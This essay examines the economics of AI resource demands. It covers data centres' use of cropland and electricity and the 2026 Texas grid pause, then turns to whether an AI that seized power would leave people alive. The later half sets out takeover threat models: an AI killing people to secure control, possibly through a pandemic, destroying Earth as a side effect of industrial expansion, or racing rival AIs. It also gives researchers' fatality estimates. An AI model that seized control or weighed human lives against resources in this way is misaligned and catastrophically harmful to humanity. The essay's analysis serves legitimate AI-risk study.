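At a 5 per cent return, someone would need $10,000 of investments to pay $500 a year for wheat. The bank UBS estimated that the median adult had less than $9,000 of wealth in 2022, and much of people's wealth is housing. Returns in a fast-growing machine economy might be far higher than 5 per cent, so small savings could be enough, but people with no savings would get no returns. A farmer who owned the hectare she worked would be fairly safe, since she could eat what she grew or sell the land at a high price.

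Governments could also share the income from land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, enough to grow wheat for three people at average yields. If governments taxed away all the rent on cropland and divided it equally, everyone could afford to rent 0.2 hectares however much solar companies bid, because higher bids would raise each person's payment by the same proportion as the rent. But governments would have to share the money across borders, which they have never done on anything like that scale.

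Pueyo doubts that such payments would last. He compares people living on the profits of machine-run companies to parasites, which usually die at high rates and survive as species by reproducing quickly. The comparison leaves out politics. Pensioners, for example, receive money for decades after they stop working, partly because they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that most voters still work, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Oil states provide some evidence for this. Norway has saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund, while Equatorial Guinea's rulers became rich and most of its people stayed poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their share before governments stop needing their work.

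Laws can also stop other users from outbidding farmers for land. China requires at least 120 million hectares to remain farmland, and in 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on agricultural land. Noahpinion favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. Laws can also divert crops from food. American rules requiring ethanol in petrol are one reason cars burn so much of the country's maize.

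### Electricity and household bills

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, this was a rise of 17 per cent, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. If solar farms like the one in the hectare example supplied all 950 TWh, they would cover about 540,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.03 per cent of the world's cropland.

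The pressure is much greater where data centres cluster. Van de Graaf reports that they use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's, and that utilities there have delayed or cancelled other connections. He says land seldom limits data centres, though they have replaced farmland in northern Virginia and Oregon.

New data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 10 cents to cover them. If data centres buy another 2 billion and the existing grid can supply it, that falls to 8.3 cents. If they require new power stations and lines costing $400 million a year, and all customers pay the same rate, it rises to 11.7 cents.

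Alabama Power plans to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027, or $100 per customer, mainly because of revenue from data centres, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. The article also cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that doubling data-centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5 per cent. Life:Powered is an advocacy group that blames rising bills mostly on policies favouring wind and solar power.

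PJM, a grid serving 13 states and Washington, DC, holds capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres. That is about $140 for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

### The pause in Texas

In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On 3 August he told them to audit data centres waiting to connect to the grid "before any data center project moves forward" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The same day ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving new power connections for data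 centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Data centres made up about 90 per cent of the projects. Many of these will probably never be built. In September ERCOT excluded 302 gigawatts of requests from its first group study and put only 66 gigawatts in the top category, which is still nearly three-quarters of the record demand.

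In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state began issuing them again on 16 November, but National Law Review reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. Some Texas towns have also adopted moratoriums and faced lawsuits, according to Tribune News Service. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a state moratorium when she takes office, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT has asked more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual energy and water use, but by 3 December only six had indicated they were willing.

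In Texas, companies with plenty of money could not get around the pause by offering more for electricity, because they needed the state's permission to connect. This is evidence against Pueyo's assumption that governments would leave markets alone, at least while voters are angry about their bills.

Disputes over data centres have so far been between people, so they aren't evidence that people can outvote machines. People own the data centres and profit from them, and a homeowner who opposes one may hold shares in it through her pension. Texas also still needs its residents' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about governments that no longer need either, and no data centre dispute has tested it yet.

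## What it would cost an AI to leave people enough to live on

Texans could delay data centres because their state government is still accountable to them. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them, so no law or election would protect anyone's farmland or electricity. People would survive only if the AI left them enough to live on. Doing so appears to require only a tiny share of the resources such an AI could eventually use, but writers on the subject disagree about whether it would spare people just because it had to give up so little.

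### The cost of a month

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, tries to estimate how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks an AI with no reason at all to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of building industry as fast as it could. He guesses that keeping people alive would delay the building by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue.

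Delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives about 16.6 billion light-years as the farthest distance that anything leaving today could ever reach, even at the speed of light. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable galaxies lost each year is

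3 ÷ 16.6 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

By delaying a month, an AI would lose 1 in 66 billion of the resources it could reach. Slower ships have a shorter range, but a delay reduces it in proportion, so the share lost is the same. An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share, because the Sun has roughly 5 billion years left and a month of its light is about 1 part in 60 billion of the remaining total.

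Greenblatt concludes that sparing people would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, so very slight concern for them could be enough for the AI to spare them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made much the same argument in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us*. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people spend far more than that on many odd causes, including honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

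### Guesses about who would die

Greenblatt still expects a takeover to kill a great many people. The AI might kill them to win or keep power, its industry might make Earth unlivable, or the AI might want people dead or altered beyond recognition. He thinks it is unlikely to want this, but says an AI could develop strong preferences about humans because so much of its training involves them.

| Cause, assuming a takeover | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
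|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | No single figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |

Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the remaining cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected toll is

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 50%

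These are one researcher's guesses, and he calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

### Seventy-seven dollars

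Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the price is low, but he thinks a low price proves very little. Earth intercepts only a tiny share of the Sun's light:

(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion when Yudkowsky made this comparison in 2024, is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. Likewise, an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would not give up Earth's sunlight just because it had so much more.

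How much the AI would have to give up depends on how it provided for people.

| What the AI leaves people | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food for everyone, made from electricity at 10% efficiency | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | a third of a cent |
| All the energy people use now, including for homes and transport | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 cent |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
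| A gap for that sunlight in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.4 million |

Yudkowsky meant the comparison to answer people who say that AI systems will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. It does answer them, because an AI that would give up only a small share of the solar system's resources by sparing Earth would still need a reason to spare it. Greenblatt and Christiano agree that it would need one.

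Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. For example, his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. But they chose a cathedral they cared about. Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion projects at $77 each, and there are far more possible projects than that, so any particular one will probably get nothing unless he has some interest in it.

A harder objection to answer is that people would only be asking the AI to let them keep what they already have. Most of us wouldn't steal $77 from a stranger, even though we wouldn't give a stranger $77. An AI that made a similar distinction might leave Earth its sunlight even if it weren't generous.

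### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about people. His argument starts with humans, the only intelligent species we can examine. We have many different preferences, and he thinks we would spend more than a millionth of our resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. If an AI's preferences were similarly varied, it would be surprising if less than a trillionth of them favoured the people who built it. Training also gives AI systems a lot of human writing to imitate and rewards them for treating people well.

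*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online answer accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a reason to doubt that an AI would pick up preferences in this way. It suggests that people's tendency to care a little about almost anything they come across is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past.

An AI might also spare people because someone else would give it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that it might meet aliens who want living humans. He also considers "acausal trade", in which parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's actions. Soares replies that rich aliens would have countless other things to buy.

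Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive, from any source, at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people from industry at about 20 per cent. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance of a motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would lower the 70 per cent to about 10. Greenblatt's optimism about industrial expansion therefore depends almost entirely on his estimate of the chance of a motive, which nobody knows how to measure.

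### A fixed price or a share

Even an AI with a real preference for keeping people alive might not accept a month's delay to do so. The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, far more than it would gain from the Sun. But killing them would still gain it more points than it lost if sparing them meant a delay that put more than 8 million stars out of its reach.

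However, the AI has far more than one star at stake. Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so each year of delay puts three or four of them out of reach. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI loses about 360 trillion points a year by waiting. It would accept a delay of about 12 minutes to save everyone on Earth, but would prefer killing them to waiting any longer.

Greenblatt has in mind a different kind of concern, which would make an AI willing to devote a small share of its resources to people however rich it becomes. He points out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* suggests one such motive, respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with that motive wouldn't want to create humans, but would avoid trampling those it found.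 If it built more powerful successors, it would want them to behave the same way.

How much an AI cares about people therefore matters less than the form its concern takes. An AI that only compares how good different arrangements of matter would be will always be tempted by an extra galaxy. An AI could spare people it didn't particularly like if it treated killing as something to avoid, almost regardless of what it would gain.

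### People as they are

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* predicts that even if an AI set aside a billionth of its resources for people, its other preferences would distort the result. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change us.

An AI with a preference for "free people getting what they want" could satisfy it in many ways. It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold everyone to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them because they far outnumber humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, and conclude that few of the ways an AI could care about people are the right ones.

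The examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival. People stuck with the morals of the 2020s would still be alive, and so would their children. But some kinds of editing people would amount to death. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires someone without consent into a very different person, so his figures already include some of the outcomes that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

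### Shelters, oceans and stored minds

An AI that cared about people but not about whales or forests could keep people alive while destroying nearly all other life on Earth. Greenblatt gives the example of one that boils the oceans but houses people in shelters. It could also store people's minds as data instead of keeping their bodies alive.

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's guess at the cost | Comparison with delay |
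|---|---|---|
| Earth and its living things | Under a billionth of its resources | A billionth equals 5.5 years |
| People, in shelters if necessary | Probably under a month's delay | A month equals 1 part in 66 billion |
| Minds stored as data and run on computers | Perhaps a trillionth or less | A trillionth equals 2 days |

His figure for keeping Earth intact may be slightly low. An AI that spared Earth while dismantling Mercury might finish about seven years later than one that stripped Earth first, and would lose 1.3 billionths of the reachable galaxies as a result. That is still a very small share, but it is more than 80 times what the AI would lose from a one-month delay.

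Storing human minds would take very little material. Estimates of the information in a human brain are often in the hundreds of terabytes, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, and DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes per gram. At roughly a milligram per person, all of humanity would fit into about 8 tonnes of DNA. The larger burden would be the time the AI spent finding and scanning everyone. Nobody knows how to scan a brain in enough detail, or whether the copy would be the same person.

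Greenblatt doesn't count becoming data as death if people agree to it, or would accept it after thinking it over. Many people would disagree, particularly those whose copies the AI stored and never ran. Anyone who counts all copying as death would need to raise Greenblatt's estimates of deaths and extinction.

Keeping humanity in existence is also much easier than keeping everyone alive. A few thousand people in one enclosure could continue the species, and an AI that cared about humanity as a kind of exhibit might keep only that many. The survival of the other 8 billion would depend on the AI caring about them as individuals.

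### Impatience and races

A month's delay would matter far more to an AI that preferred to have things sooner. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, everything is worth about 0.4 per cent less if it arrives a month late. An AI that discounted the future at that rate would lose about 270 million times as much by sparing people as one that cared only about how many galaxies it finally reached. Slight concern for people would not be enough to make it accept that loss. Greenblatt replies that impatient AI systems would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won. They would also be more willing to accept a deal with people.

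An AI might also care slightly about keeping people alive but never get around to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are almost always bad at looking after small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage better, but he doesn't rule out that it would fail in the same way.

An AI that is racing other AIs also gives up more by leaving people enough to live on. Suppose two rivals have industries of equal size, and one pauses for a month to protect people.

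| Time for industry to double | Size of the paused industry after a month, compared with its rival |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% |
| 1 month | 50% |
| 1 week | 5% |

An AI willing to give up a 66-billionth of the universe might still refuse to give up half its strength during a war. Christiano worries most about this kind of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI systems that don't prioritize power will probably lose influence to those that do, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if a system is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people want.

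If both rivals paused for the same month, neither would fall behind and each would lose almost nothing. Two AI systems that cared slightly about people would therefore both gain from an agreement, if each could check that the other was keeping it. A rival that cared nothing about people would have no reason to sign unless it got something in return.

### Killing to win

An AI that cared enough about people to protect them from industry could still care far too little to spare them during the takeover. If killing most of humanity raised its chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent, sparing them would mean giving up 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, about 660 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Greenblatt says only a strong motive would greatly reduce these deaths, for example if keeping people alive were one of the AI's main aims.

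The danger is greatest if the AI is only a little stronger than people, because it might need to cause a pandemic to take control, whereas a very powerful AI could do so without one. Human allies might also be useful to an AI for a while, which would be a reason for it to kill fewer people. Failed attempts to take control could also kill people.

Soares thinks an AI worried about people building a rival would find it easier to kill them than to watch them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* replies that several superintelligent guards for every person would need little energy compared with a human body. If computers reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, 100 guards, each with as much computing power as a human brain, would together use about 20 watts, a fifth of what the person's body uses.

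Levin, a critic of Greenblatt's estimate, thinks it gives too little weight to resistance. He argues that if people saw that machines were about to boil the oceans, they would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or convince it that it had to exterminate them. He finds it hard to imagine an AI that killed billions as a side effect and left the rest alone. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise very suddenly once they fail.

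So Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His estimates cover all the ways superintelligence might turn out, including those without a takeover:

- a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people;
- an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent;
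- a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evidence of enormous harm is not evidence of extinction, because people are widely scattered, live in different circumstances and may adapt. A case for extinction has to explain why none of this would keep some people alive. Plagues and wars are closer comparisons than air crashes, in which all the passengers hit the ground together, and they often stop before killing everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the Second World War.

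Wars often end before the losing side is wiped out because it surrenders. Japan surrendered in 1945 with most of its people alive, and the winners then had no military reason to go on killing. Levin is right that people can't surrender to an industry that is boiling the oceans around them. But an AI that built the shelters first and offered people a place in them would give them much less reason to fight to the death. That takes planning, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might not do it.

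### Trading with something stronger

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI might spare people out of self-interest. He imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal. Stealing is the best option if nobody responds, but buying is better than stealing and being punished. The AI therefore buys as long as people can credibly threaten to fine it or limit its electricity.

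Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, an AI that takes too much will drive them away and have less to take later. If they can't leave, a patient AI still has a reason to let them keep producing, as a king who lives on taxes does better if the farms survive. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, people can threaten to make only what they need to live. The AI can't steal goods that nobody has made yet, so it may pay for them in advance. People are worse off at each step, but in Thompson's model the worst outcome occurs only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

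An AI that could take what people own would have more reason to let them live if it were patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it could either seize everything, worth 300, and leave people to starve, or take 30 a year indefinitely. If it discounts the future at a rate *r*, the yearly payments are worth 30 ÷ *r*. At 5 per cent a year that is 600, so it lets people live. At 15 per cent it is only 200, so it takes everything at once.

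Competition between AI systems has opposite effects in the two arguments. In a race, it gives each AI a reason to neglect people, but in Thompson's model it lets people flee to a rival AI, which helps them only if a rival will take them in. Almost any rival would welcome refugees who produced more than they used, but those who produced less would depend on charity.

The trading argument is weakest once machines can do people's work. In the example, suppose the AI could put machines on people's land and earn 50 a year from them after costs. It would then gain more by removing the people, whatever its discount rate, because it would get both the 300 and a larger yearly income. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from eating a biscuit, he won't pay you $77 for it if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Trade alone would save the 16 people fed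 by a hectare of wheat only if their work were worth more to the AI than that of the 110 or so chips it could run on solar panels in the same field.
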